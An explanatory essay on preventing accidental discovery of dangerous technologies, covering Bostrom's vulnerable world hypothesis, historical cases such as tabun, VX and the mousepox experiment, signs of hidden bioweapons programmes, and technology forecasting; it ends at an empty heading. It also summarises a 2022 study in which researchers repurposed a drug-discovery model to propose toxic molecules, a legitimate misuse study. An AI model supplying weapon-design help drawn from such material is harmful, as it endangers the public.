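# Preventing the Accidental Discovery of Dangerous Technologies: Intelligence Sharing, International Law and Early Warning

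## What counts as discovering a dangerous technology by accident, and has it happened?

Accidental discovery here means finding a dangerous capability or effect while looking for something else, or while unaware of the danger. A chemist who makes a nerve gas while looking for a better insecticide is an example. The subject falls under both the study of global catastrophic risks, which are events that could kill a large share of humanity, and arms control, the ways states limit one another's weapons.

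Arms control usually starts from a known danger. Governments know what a nuclear warhead does, and they argue over who may own one. To stop a weapons programme they have identified, they can share secret intelligence about it, or they can agree on a law against it and penalise whoever breaks it. But when the researchers themselves do not know what they are about to find, spies cannot learn it from them and treaty drafters cannot name it. Whether states could still do anything useful depends on what kind of ignorance they face and how long it lasts, and there is some historical evidence on both.

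### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and make up most of those drawn so far. Gray balls do moderate harm, or mix harm with benefit. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity cannot put a ball back, because it cannot un-invent a technology. No one has yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy.

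Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, it will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for three features of the present world: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something highly illegal; no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake; and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom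 leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but holds that it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to feel confident that it is false.

He then sorts the possible black balls into four types:

- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who discover it devastate civilization without meaning to. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.
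- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a handful of people with the will to cause it are enough.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, such as states, have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the sum of their actions devastates civilization.

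The more destructive a Type-1 technology is, the less easy it has to be to make before it threatens civilization. A weapon that destroys one city would have to be extremely easy to make, because hundreds of separate people would have to use it. A pathogen that kills billions from a single release would only have to be moderately easy to make.

The typology sorts technologies by who does the damage and why, not by how they were discovered, so an accidental discovery could belong to any of its types. A weapons laboratory could find an easy route to mass destruction after years of trying, or a student could find it in an afternoon while working on a different project. Only the definition of Type-0 involves ignorance. Bostrom describes it as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people needed for catastrophe is zero.

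### What the discoverers do not know

Before a dangerous technology is discovered, people may be unaware of one of three things. They may not know that the technology is possible. They may know that it is possible but not that it is dangerous. Or outsiders may understand the danger well but not know that someone is working towards the technology.

These are very different problems for a government. Intelligence services find out what other people know and do, so they may discover a hidden project, but they cannot obtain a fact of nature that nobody has learned. Similarly, the parties to a treaty can prohibit a weapon they understand, even if they cannot see who is building it, but they struggle to describe a weapon that none of them has imagined. Ordinary arms control deals almost entirely with hidden projects, whereas in an accidental discovery the researchers themselves lack at least one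 of the other two facts.

The word "accident" also needs a limit. A laboratory leak of a known virus is an accident but not a discovery. Accidental discoveries also vary in how foreseeable they are. A chemist who develops insecticides has some reason to expect that one of them will harm people, and a research team may note a dangerous outcome as a remote possibility and then go ahead. Most real cases fall somewhere in this range.

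Accidental discoveries also differ in how they cause harm. In a first-trial harm, the first experiment or first use causes the catastrophe. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which exploded with more than double the calculated force, is a smaller-scale analogue. A misusable finding harms nobody by itself but shows others how to do great harm. In a delayed harm, people adopt a technology widely before anyone notices the damage, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that turned out to deplete the ozone layer. First-trial harm is closest to Bostrom's Type-0. A misusable finding becomes a Type-1 danger if individuals can exploit it and a Type-2a danger if states have reason to. Delayed harm is closest to Type-2b, because the damage usually comes from many users who each add a little.

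People could intervene before the discovery, between the discovery and the recognition that it is dangerous, or between recognition and harm. For a first-trial harm, only intervention before the discovery helps, because the experiment that reveals the danger also causes the disaster. With a delayed harm, the product is on sale for a long time before anyone understands the danger. For a misusable finding, the best opportunity comes after recognition, because somebody still has to turn the knowledge into a weapon and use it. But recognition is seldom a single event. The discoverer may see the danger years before a foreign government does, and what happens in those years depends on whom the discoverer tells.

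### Tabun, 1936

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German chemical combine IG Farben, was looking for new pesticides when he discovered tabun. *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 2025 review, dates the discovery to 23 December 1936. A spilled drop of the compound narrowed his pupils, restricted his breathing and gave him a headache. Tabun was the first of the G-series nerve agents, poisons that attack the nervous system and kill by paralysing the breathing.

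Schrader recognized the danger of tabun very soon after discovering it because he felt its effects himself. Jeffrey Lockwood writes in his history of insects as weapons that Schrader understood its strategic meaning and reported it to the Army Weapons Office in Berlin. He had little choice, since a 1935 decree obliged German firms to report inventions with military potential. The army summoned him to demonstrate tabun on animals, and the officers who watched were amazed at how fast it acted. They moved him to a new, better-equipped laboratory in Elberfeld, where he found sarin in 1938. Army tests found sarin to be ten times as toxic as tabun.

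A duty to report dangerous findings improves safety only if the body that receives the reports would rather not have the technology. In this case, the duty worked as its drafters intended, and the report promptly reached a government that wanted a weapon.

International law already partly covered the subject. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in battle after the First World War, in which toxic agents caused about a million casualties and some 90,000 deaths, according to The New Atlantis (2010). States continued to develop such weapons between the wars. Lockwood adds that Italy's use of mustard gas in Ethiopia brought no international repercussions, and that the Axis powers concluded from this that they could obey the ban only when it suited them. A broader definition of forbidden chemicals would not have changed their thinking, because breaking the ban had no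 consequences.

Germany went on to make 60 tons of sarin and at least 12,000 tons of tabun, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*. Hitler never used the tabun, which The New Atlantis attributes partly to German intelligence. The Allies learned of tabun only near the end of the war, when they found munitions filled with it. Germany had therefore known about this new class of weapon for about eight years before its enemies did.

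After the Second World War, Britain took over large German stocks of nerve agents, and the United States and the Soviet Union later produced thousands of tons of their own. Tabun was first used in war in February 1984, 47 years after the spilled drop, when Iraq attacked Iranian troops at Majnoon Island. *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* reports that several thousand people were poisoned there and more than 300 died within half an hour.

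The same article dates the first synthesis of a nerve agent to 1854, about eight decades before anyone used one as a weapon on a large scale. Its dates may be unreliable, since it also places tabun in 1938, two years later than the other accounts do. If the 1854 date is right, chemists had a compound of this kind for generations without seeing a weapon in it, and Schrader, who quickly recognized the danger because he happened to breathe his compound in, would be the exception.

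### The V-series nerve agents, 1952–1957

Britain's chemical-weapons scientists, at Porton Down in Wiltshire, studied the German agents in the years after the war. By the early 1950s they were running out of ideas. They could not predict from a compound's structure how poisonous it would be, so they worked by trial and error, with too few staff. In January 1951 the Ministry of Supply, which oversaw their work, asked the chemical industry's trade association to have its members pass on anything unusually toxic. The firms sent little of interest. A year later the scientists' advisory board concluded that further changes to the known nerve gases would probably yield little of value.

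Pesticide chemists then found what Porton Down was missing. Between 1952 and 1953, at least three companies independently identified a new family of compounds that killed insects and mites. One was amiton, which the British chemist Ranajit Ghosh prepared in 1952 at Plant Protection Limited, a subsidiary of the chemical company ICI. ICI began selling it as an insecticide in 1954 but withdrew it around 1958, having decided that it was too poisonous to people for farm use.

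Porton Down had the compound long before the withdrawal. Plant Protection passed it on, or one almost identical, most probably in late 1952 or early 1953. Historians have not established how much the company understood when it did so. In July 1953 a ministry official thanked ICI for its latest item, which now lay "well within the barbed wire fence". That November a chemist on the advisory board called it "an entirely new lead in the nerve gas field".

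This discovery was accidental only for the pesticide makers. The military had been asking for such a compound for two years, in letters that described the purpose as protection against toxic materials in war. The molecule could become a weapon only because somebody was looking for one and had a channel to people who were looking for something else. The firms themselves tended to abandon such compounds. Fisons, another pesticide maker, told the ministry in 1957 that exceptional toxicity to mammals was "the signal for doing no further work on the subject". After a visit to the drug company Glaxo, scientists from Porton Down noted hopefully that "Glaxo's failures may be Porton's successes".

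Left alone, then, the companies would have dropped many of the most dangerous substances early for commercial reasons and learned little about them. State interest removed this modest natural safeguard. The safeguard was never complete, because three firms reached the same chemistry within about a year, and if any one of them had kept quiet, that would have delayed the finding only briefly.

By May 1954 the British government had passed information about amiton and a more toxic relative to Edgewood Arsenal in the United States and the Suffield Experimental Station in Canada. The three countries already exchanged chemical-weapons research at regular conferences. Nobody in London knew whether the Soviet Union had made the same discovery. In July 1956 a British cabinet committee, looking for savings, abandoned plans for large-scale production of nerve agents and decided to destroy the remaining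 stocks. In February 1957 the US Army chose VX, one of the family of agents Britain had discovered, for mass production, and the United States went on to build the arsenal that Britain had given up. The exchange achieved its purpose of improving the partners' weapons and defences, but whether sharing intelligence reduces danger depends on what the recipients want to do with it.

The work on V-agents, which grew out of a failed insecticide, did not stay secret for long either. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union and France knew about it. Between 1960 and 1972 chemists in seven countries published on V-agents in scientific journals, and in 1975 British journalists found a formerly secret VX patent in a public library. In the mid-1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made small quantities of VX for assassinations. When the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such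 weapons, came into force in 1997, Russia declared more than 15,000 metric tons of a V-agent and the United States about 4,000 metric tons of VX.

### The mousepox experiment, 2001

The Australian researchers Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were looking for a way to control mouse plagues. They altered the mousepox virus, which does not affect people, and the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all its wars combined, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. The worry was that someone reintroducing smallpox might alter it in the same way to defeat the vaccine.

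The researchers had raised the possibility of a lethal virus before the experiment, though press reports treated the result as a complete surprise. Democracy Now!, for example, reported on 24 January 2001 that the team had accidentally created a virus that killed every one of its victims. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers sent their proposal to the biosafety committee of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and to the government's advisory committee on genetic manipulation. In it, they mentioned that they might create a virus lethal to the mice, but they thought this unlikely because earlier test animals had resisted mousepox. Jackson said that neither committee raised any concern beyond routine containment, and that four papers had already appeared on comparable changes to pox viruses.

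So the team had foreseen the biological outcome, at least as a remote possibility, and specialists could have read about something similar. But the review committees missed its implications for human disease. They assessed whether the experiment might endanger laboratory workers or the environment, and reasonably approved it on those grounds, since the virus was harmless to people. An experiment can easily pass that test and still produce a finding that could be misused, because a committee checking containment has no reason to consider what readers could learn from the result.

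After getting the result, the researchers recognized the problem themselves and consulted Australian colleagues and two leading authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The head of CSIRO contacted the Australian government, which did not object to publication because it found no breach of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. The convention prohibits biological agents that have no peaceful or defensive justification, and pest control is a peaceful purpose. Democracy Now! reported that the team ended the project and decided to go public after internal discussion. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001.

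One of the government's reasons for publication was to warn other laboratories. Without a warning, another group might repeat the accident by making a similar change to a contagious virus, perhaps a worse one, without considering what it could produce. Critics said that the paper gave bioterrorists a way around the smallpox vaccine. On this view, it created an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

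Which side was right depends on two things nobody had measured: how many laboratories were likely to stumble on the same effect, and how many people wanted to misuse it and lacked only this knowledge. The earlier papers made publishing less risky, because much of the information was already in print, but they also weaken the argument that publishing served as a warning. Four publications on related viruses had not made the review committees think of smallpox, so another paper might not have alerted anyone either if the press had not covered it.

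The press took up the mousepox work partly by chance. The Federation of American Scientists relates that Ramshaw mentioned the coming article to *New Scientist* shortly before it was published, in an interview about a different subject. Attention returned in October 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in the United States. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The letters had no link with the mousepox work, but *Dual-use decision making* dates the arrival of the "dual-use dilemma" in policy circles to that year. The dilemma is that the same research can serve both good and hostile ends. The debate was still going in 2009, when Jackson and Ramshaw discussed their case in an interview, *The mousepox experience*.

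### A drug-discovery model, 2022

The most recent of the four cases differs from the others because the people involved set out to find the danger. Companies use machine-learning models to propose new medicines, and normally try to avoid toxicity. Fabio Urbina and colleagues instead used such a model to look for toxic molecules, to see what would happen, and reported the test in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022). The accident, so far as there was one, happened earlier, when the field developed this capability without properly considering that it could also be used to design toxic molecules.

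In passages reprinted on the website Law in Action, the authors ask whether enthusiasm for AI-designed drugs might suddenly turn into alarm about AI-designed toxins. They call on their field to discuss the subject openly and ask how anyone could prevent misuse, whether by locking the tools away, monitoring software downloads or restricting sales to certain groups. They say they have only "vaguely described" their work, and warn that a hostile state or another actor could take it to the "next logical step".

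The vague description is a compromise between the two positions in the mousepox argument. It alerts other developers to the danger while withholding detail that would help an attacker. How well this works depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the detail. With a new pathogen, nearly all of it may. But when the technology is commercially available software, knowing that it can serve another purpose may be a large part of what an attacker needs. The paper's phrase "logical step" suggests that the researchers did not think much work remained.

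The test led to a discussion about controls, and its main effect was to raise the question of misuse with people who had been thinking about medicines. The models of 2022 are long out of date, so the test doesn't show what current systems can do. It is still the only one of the four cases in which researchers looked for the overlooked danger before anyone was known to have exploited it. They could do so easily because the model only proposed poisons, whereas a chemist running the same check on an insecticide programme would have to make them.

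### What the four cases have in common

All four are misusable findings. When they were made, the discoveries hurt at most a chemist and some laboratory animals. None came near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so in his terms they are gray balls. They are evidence that researchers do find dangerous things while looking for something else, but much weaker evidence of how bad such a find could be.

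| Case | What the researchers sought | Who saw the danger, and how soon | What they did with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabun, 1936 | New pesticides | Schrader, almost at once, after exposure to a spilled drop | IG Farben reported it to the army; Germany made at least 12,000 tons and never used them |
| V-series agents, 1952–53 | Insecticides, especially against mites | Porton Down by 1953; how much the company saw is unclear | Britain informed the United States and Canada by May 1954; the US Army chose VX for production in 1957 |
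| Mousepox, 2001 | A way to control mouse numbers | The researchers, who had noted a lethal result beforehand as unlikely and saw its wider meaning afterwards | They consulted experts and the government, ended the project and published |
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | Medicines originally; in the test, proof that misuse was possible | The authors of the test, when the tools were already in use | They published a warning and left out detail |

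In the two chemical cases, the longest of the three intervals was between recognition and harm. Tabun took 47 years to reach a battlefield, and some four decades separate amiton from the cult's assassinations. Treating such delays as normal would be a mistake, because nerve agents require factories, trained chemists and a means of delivery to kill on a large scale, and for most of that time the states that owned them chose not to use them. The interval would be much shorter, or absent, for a finding that a few people could exploit with ordinary equipment.

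Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they are a biased sample because some kinds of cases are more likely to become public than others. The V-agents are known in detail because Britain released its archives; a comparable discovery in a more secretive state might never become public. Cases that led to no harm are also easy to miss, because companies that dropped a chemical for its high toxicity had no reason to publish it. Historians therefore don't know how many dangerous things researchers have found by accident, or what share of them led to harm.

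A more serious distortion affects the worst outcomes. Bostrom finds no case of a human civilization destroyed by its own inventions, though he mentions local populations whose technology may have contributed to their ruin, such as the people of Easter Island, who cut down their forests. Archaeologists can study that collapse because other societies survived it. If a discovery had killed everyone, nobody would be left to add it to the table. Anyone looking back on the past century would therefore find no such discovery, whether the chance of one had been one in a million or one in two.

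The argument is weaker for smaller disasters. An event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but the survivors could record it. The absence of any such event from the history of technology therefore counts as evidence, though it covers only the short period in which people have had the means to cause one. For disasters that would kill nearly everyone, even evidence from the natural world is biased. Bostrom remarks that if the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the high levels of the distant past would probably have disrupted the evolution of complex life, and human civilization might never have arisen.

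## What can be detected before a discovery is made?

To prevent an accidental discovery, a government would have to identify the dangerous project among many harmless ones before the discovery is made. Intelligence services already try to do something similar when they search for secret weapons programmes. They look for signals, which are observable facts that are more likely if a project is dangerous than if it is not. A single signal seldom proves that a project is dangerous, but several together can justify a closer look.

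### The signs of a secret programme

Most signals come from what a weapons programme needs or from what it has to hide. The Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes produced both kinds. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reconstructs both programmes, partly from visits to 16 Soviet facilities and interviews with more than a hundred of the scientists.

A programme has to buy equipment and materials, and these purchases can reveal it. The Soviet Ministry of Trade secretly bought equipment and laboratory animals, and the KGB obtained exotic strains of bacteria and viruses. In 1990 Iraq had trouble importing growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, and it later made its own from whey, cornstarch and other local ingredients. Buildings and recruitment can also reveal a programme. A building's containment may be much stricter than the declared work requires.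 Both the Soviet Union and Iraq recruited top graduates, and the Soviet recruits went to work in closed cities that appeared on no map.

Secrecy is also a signal. Newcomers to Soviet laboratories, who thought they had come to study how microbes cause disease, found it odd that they could not talk to the scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Outsiders can sometimes notice secrecy too. Serguei Popov, a Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the United States, saw that his former colleagues were publishing only a few poor papers and concluded that the old restrictions were back.

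Stated intent is the least reliable of these signs. In 1938 the Soviet defence minister declared the Red Army "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack in kind. In 1975, while a new programme was under way, a Soviet diplomat said the country had no biological weapons.

All of this evidence depends on somebody in the programme knowing what the work is for. That person orders the special equipment, imposes the secrecy and invents the cover story. A researcher who is unaware of the danger buys ordinary supplies, hires ordinary graduates, publishes the results and truthfully states a harmless purpose. Foreign agents watching Gerhard Schrader in November 1936, a month before he found tabun, would have seen a chemist looking for insecticides. The events that could have alerted them, such as his move to a better laboratory, came only after he reported to the army.

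The mousepox researchers left a trace before their discovery when they mentioned a lethal virus in their proposal. They had sent the proposal openly to their review committees, so obtaining it did not require spying.

### Biopreparat

Even deliberate programmes, which produce these signals, can go unrecognized for years. The Soviet leadership ordered a modern biological weapons programme in 1971. In 1972 it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and in 1973 it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian industrial organization, as cover. Smithson estimates that the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, some 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. Many of its plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale.

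The programme's organizers limited what even its own scientists knew. New scientists began with what looked like ordinary research. At the second level of clearance, officials told them that they were defending the country against an aggressive American programme. They learned that the work was offensive only at the third level, and few knew everything that happened in their own institute. A foreign service that recruited a scientist at the second level could therefore have received a sincere but false account of the programme's purpose.

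Western governments saw parts of the Soviet biological weapons programme. By 1957, American analysts had aerial pictures of Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested germs on animals. In a 1965 report, they still would not call it a biological test site, because its test grids were small and unlike those at the proving grounds they knew, and it had no sophisticated airstrip. Comparing a site with known installations works badly even for an unfamiliar version of a familiar weapon.

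In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Within a year the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four informants, including a doctor whose colleagues had treated patients with symptoms that did not fit this explanation. The agency later concluded, correctly, that the plant had leaked anthrax, but it thought an explosion had released 10 kilograms of it in dried form. On Smithson's account, somebody had failed to replace a ventilation filter, and about 100 grams got out, a hundredth of the agency's estimate.

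During the 1980s, American analysts linked at least seven military facilities to the Soviet biological weapons programme. They also concluded, partly from scientific publications, that Soviet scientists were trying to engineer more dangerous pathogens. The programme was therefore partly detected, but the warnings did not convince everyone who received them. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said that the estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". The British and American governments also assumed that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

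This changed after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the West in 1992. In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax in the two decades after it endorsed the convention. The CIA and the US Defense Department thought he exaggerated the quantities, but visitors to the production plants were later astonished by their capacity.

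Some of his listeners did not believe the science either. One American debriefer dismissed his description of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". According to Smithson, the debriefers could not understand why any army would want to improve on a disease as deadly as Ebola. American intelligence officers waited eight years to debrief Popov, and then hardly asked about his past work. These officials had witnesses who understood the danger and wanted to explain it, but no such witness exists before an accidental discovery.

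Iraq was less successful at hiding its programme. Israeli and American agencies began warning about it in the late 1980s, and United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit it in 1995. But the inspectors were working inside Iraq, four years after it had lost a war, and were looking for weapons that its government knew it had made.

### A search among 100,000 projects

MacEachin complained that the analysts claimed too much. False alarms are a problem in any search for something rare, even when the test is very good. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 research projects would lead to a dangerous discovery, and that an intelligence service has a test that flags 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The test will flag 9 dangerous projects and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged projects will be dangerous.

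Now suppose a second country's service runs its own test, with the same error rates, and the two governments pursue only the projects both services flag. On average, both services flag 8.1 dangerous projects (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) and about 10 harmless ones (99,990 × 0.01 × 0.01). The governments now have a list of about 18 projects instead of a thousand, and about 45 per cent of those are dangerous. However, they miss about two dangerous projects instead of one.

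Each flag multiplies the odds that a project is dangerous by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a flag if the project is dangerous divided by the chance of one if it is harmless. Here the ratio is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. One flag raises them to 90 to 9,999, and a second raises them to 8,100 to 9,999, which is the same 45 per cent probability.

If dangerous projects look just like the others, each test flags both kinds at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A project flagged by both services then has a 0.01 per cent chance of being dangerous, the same as one picked at random. Sharing results therefore helps only if dangerous projects differ from the others in some way the tests can detect.

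| What the governments have | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with a real signal | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% |
| Two tests, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 8.1 | about 100 | 7.5% |
| Two independent tests without any signal, each flagging 1% of all projects | 0.001 | about 10 | 0.01% |

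The 45 per cent figure assumes that the two services' errors are independent, meaning that one service's mistake about a project does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. Errors are often not independent in practice, because services may buy the same satellite images, rely on the same defector or share a belief, as Britain and the United States did about nuclear powers and germ weapons. In the third row of the table, the second service repeats only one in ten of the first service's false alarms, yet the share of flags that are correct falls from 45 to 7.5 per cent.

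Sharing can also help when each government holds a fact that means nothing on its own. One may know that an institute has bought an unusual machine, and another that its staff have stopped publishing. Together, these facts may be a warning sign, but only if dangerous institutes differ observably from harmless ones. The earlier example optimistically assumes a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous projects. No intelligence service has such a test for discoveries that the researchers themselves do not expect.

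### Reading open science

Since unwitting researchers have no reason to hide their work, any useful information about it is probably public, or at least recorded in grant proposals and company files. But intelligence agencies are poorly equipped to follow open science, as the National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) describes for the United States.

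The United States accounts for only about a quarter of the world's spending on research and development, and Asia accounts for about 42 per cent. Foreign scientists may refuse to talk to an intelligence agency, or may talk in order to mislead it. Some conferences admit only people who will share information in return. The agencies also lack a dedicated budget for travel to foreign laboratories. The National Academies recommended that the agencies collect more open information on foreign scientific advances and young companies.

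At a workshop for the same study, Jason Matheny, then a White House science official, said that the agencies were not well organized to judge new commercial and dual-use technologies, partly because tools for analysing open sources are awkward to use on classified computer systems. According to the National Academies, Captain James Borghardt of the US Navy's overseas research office told the workshop that about eight scientists covered each region of the world and that the office managed their knowledge by hand. Both men were giving their own views, not the study's findings.

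Computers can read far more than a small group of people can. In September 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American intelligence agencies, announced a programme to find emerging technologies automatically, called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) (IARPA, 2011). IARPA described the programme as based on the hypothesis that a technology leaves visible traces in public papers and patents as it emerges.

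Matheny, who directed IARPA before his White House post, said in AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security* that scientists often start citing a small group of papers much more frequently before a breakthrough. He added that once a concept has matured, authors stop spelling out its acronym because they expect readers to know it.

*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents* (Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues) describes a system that the defence company BAE Systems built with the programme's funding. The system scans millions of documents in English and Chinese for technical terms and calculates more than 200 indicators, such as how many inventors use a term and how often patents describe the technology as already in use. A statistical model combines these indicators to predict whether use of the term will grow. To test the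 system, the team gave it patents up to a certain year and compared its predictions with what inventors wrote three years later.

In English patents, the system found 49 per cent of the terms whose use later rose significantly, and about 52 per cent of its positive predictions seem to have been right (the paper does not label the second figure clearly). In Chinese patents, the figures were 47 and 61 per cent. Babko-Malaya and colleagues think its positive predictions were more often right in Chinese because a larger share of the terms there were rising. The same arithmetic applies as with the 100,000 projects, except that rising terms are common.

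A list that is half right is valuable to an analyst deciding what to read first. But the best predictors were measures of past growth, so the system is strongest on technologies that are already spreading. Using data up to 2007, it gave "quantum computing" a score of zero for the next three years because the term had seldom appeared in patents. That may have been a fair prediction about patents up to 2010, but it was a poor guide to the subject's importance. One of the separate indicators, the number of inventors who describe a term as an invention, ranked quantum computing first among ten terms. The team took this as a hint that single indicators might identify newer technologies that the combined score misses.

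IARPA also gathered forecasts from people through its SciCast tournament, which put over 700 questions about science and technology to more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. By IARPA's own account, the forecasts beat its accuracy benchmarks by up to 40 per cent. However, someone had to write each question, so participants could forecast only developments that an organizer or another participant had already thought of.

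### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Several researchers have checked how many old forecasts came true. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes that might explain a forecast's success and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon mattered. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates from that study as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones.

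In these rates, a forecast counts as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Some of the failures may therefore have been right about the technology but wrong about the year. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. For somebody worried about a danger, knowing whether it will happen is usually more useful than knowing when.

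Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined 769 forecasts from 16 older reports on technology, economics, energy and other subjects, and could verify 435. Every method did better than uninformed guessing, and trend analysis did better than expert opinion. How far ahead a forecast looked made no difference to its accuracy. This need not contradict the earlier result, because all of these forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, so Mullins was comparing long periods with still longer ones. She could not build a model that distinguished accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones, so a reader of a new forecast has little basis for judging whether it will prove accurate. The organization that commissioned the work chose the reports partly for their rigour, and forecasts from a random selection might have been less accurate.

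The accuracy of technology forecasts varies a great deal by subject. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications were correct. Kahn and Wiener may have been lucky in this field, but computing also has long, steady trends that forecasters can extend. Forecasters have no such trend to work from when a hazard appears suddenly in one experiment.

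The most favourable result comes from military forecasting. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020 that writers had published between 1990 and 2000, some of them in a novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and the overall accuracy was "quite high". However, an army can make such forecasts come true by paying for the technology, which is not how accidental discoveries arise. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions that were too vague to check and those about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the kinds most relevant to a catastrophe.

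All these studies start from a list of forecasts and count how many came true, so they don't count discoveries that nobody forecast. A forecaster who correctly named ten technologies but missed an eleventh that turned out to be catastrophic would get a perfect score. To measure surprise, a researcher would have to start from a list of important discoveries and count how many somebody had forecast.

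### Growth and danger

Horizon scanning is meant to fill this gap. It is a systematic search for early hints of developments that may matter later, including unlikely ones. Britain's Horizon Scanning Centre, for example, had a database, Delta Scan, for science and technology and a related system, Sigma Scan, for public policy and social issues. The US Defense Department wanted to be surprised less often by new technology, and a National Academies report for the department, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), compared Delta Scan with two other systems.

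Experts who scan for surprises tend to return to what they know. The National Academies committee found one technology forecast insightful but not particularly surprising. It mostly covered well-understood technologies, with too little attention to wild cards and indirect effects. The committee also wanted more signposts, which are events that show where a technology is heading. Signposts can be useful even when the forecast is uncertain, because observers know what to watch for, but someone has to imagine a danger before choosing a signpost for it.

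An organization's purpose also influences what its scanners notice. NATO circulates "Technology Watch Cards" that describe how particular technologies may develop. Its chief scientist, Bryan Wells, told the National Academies workshop that the cards cover opportunities for the allies more than threats because their classification level is low. Classified work covers some of the threats. Wells also expected disruption to come more often from combinations of technologies than from single ones. NATO's list had eight broad areas, which form 28 possible pairs and 56 groups of three, so assessing each technology separately would miss most of the possible sources of disruption.

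It is harder to predict that a field will produce a dangerous discovery than to predict that it will grow. Many technical terms become more common every year, so developers can train a model on thousands of past cases and check its predictions three years later. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of dangerous accidental discoveries from which a model could learn to recognize such projects in advance.

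A field's growth is also a poor measure of its danger. Mouse control was not growing rapidly in 2001, and ICI withdrew amiton from sale within a few years, so a system that ranked fields by growth would probably have ranked both low. Such a system might have been more useful for a delayed harm such as that of chlorofluorocarbons, because a forecast that a substance will soon be widely used is a good reason to study its side effects early. The forecast would not identify those effects, but it would help scientists choose which products to test first.

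For other kinds of harm, experts have to reason from how a technology works. Biologists did this with mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and saw a possible danger before anyone had made such an organism. This reasoning can produce a weak signal where a researcher's behaviour gives none. Suppose that experts could narrow the 100,000 projects to 5,000 in fields with a plausible route to disaster, and that 8 of the 10 dangerous projects were among them. The chance that a project on the list is dangerous would rise sixteenfold, from 0.01 to 0.16 per cent, but the list would still contain 624 harmless projects for every dangerous one. A government could not sensibly stop all 5,000 projects. It could, however, ask reviewers to consider what each result might make possible, which the mousepox committees had no instructions to do.

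## What does sharing a warning achieve, and when does it spread the danger?

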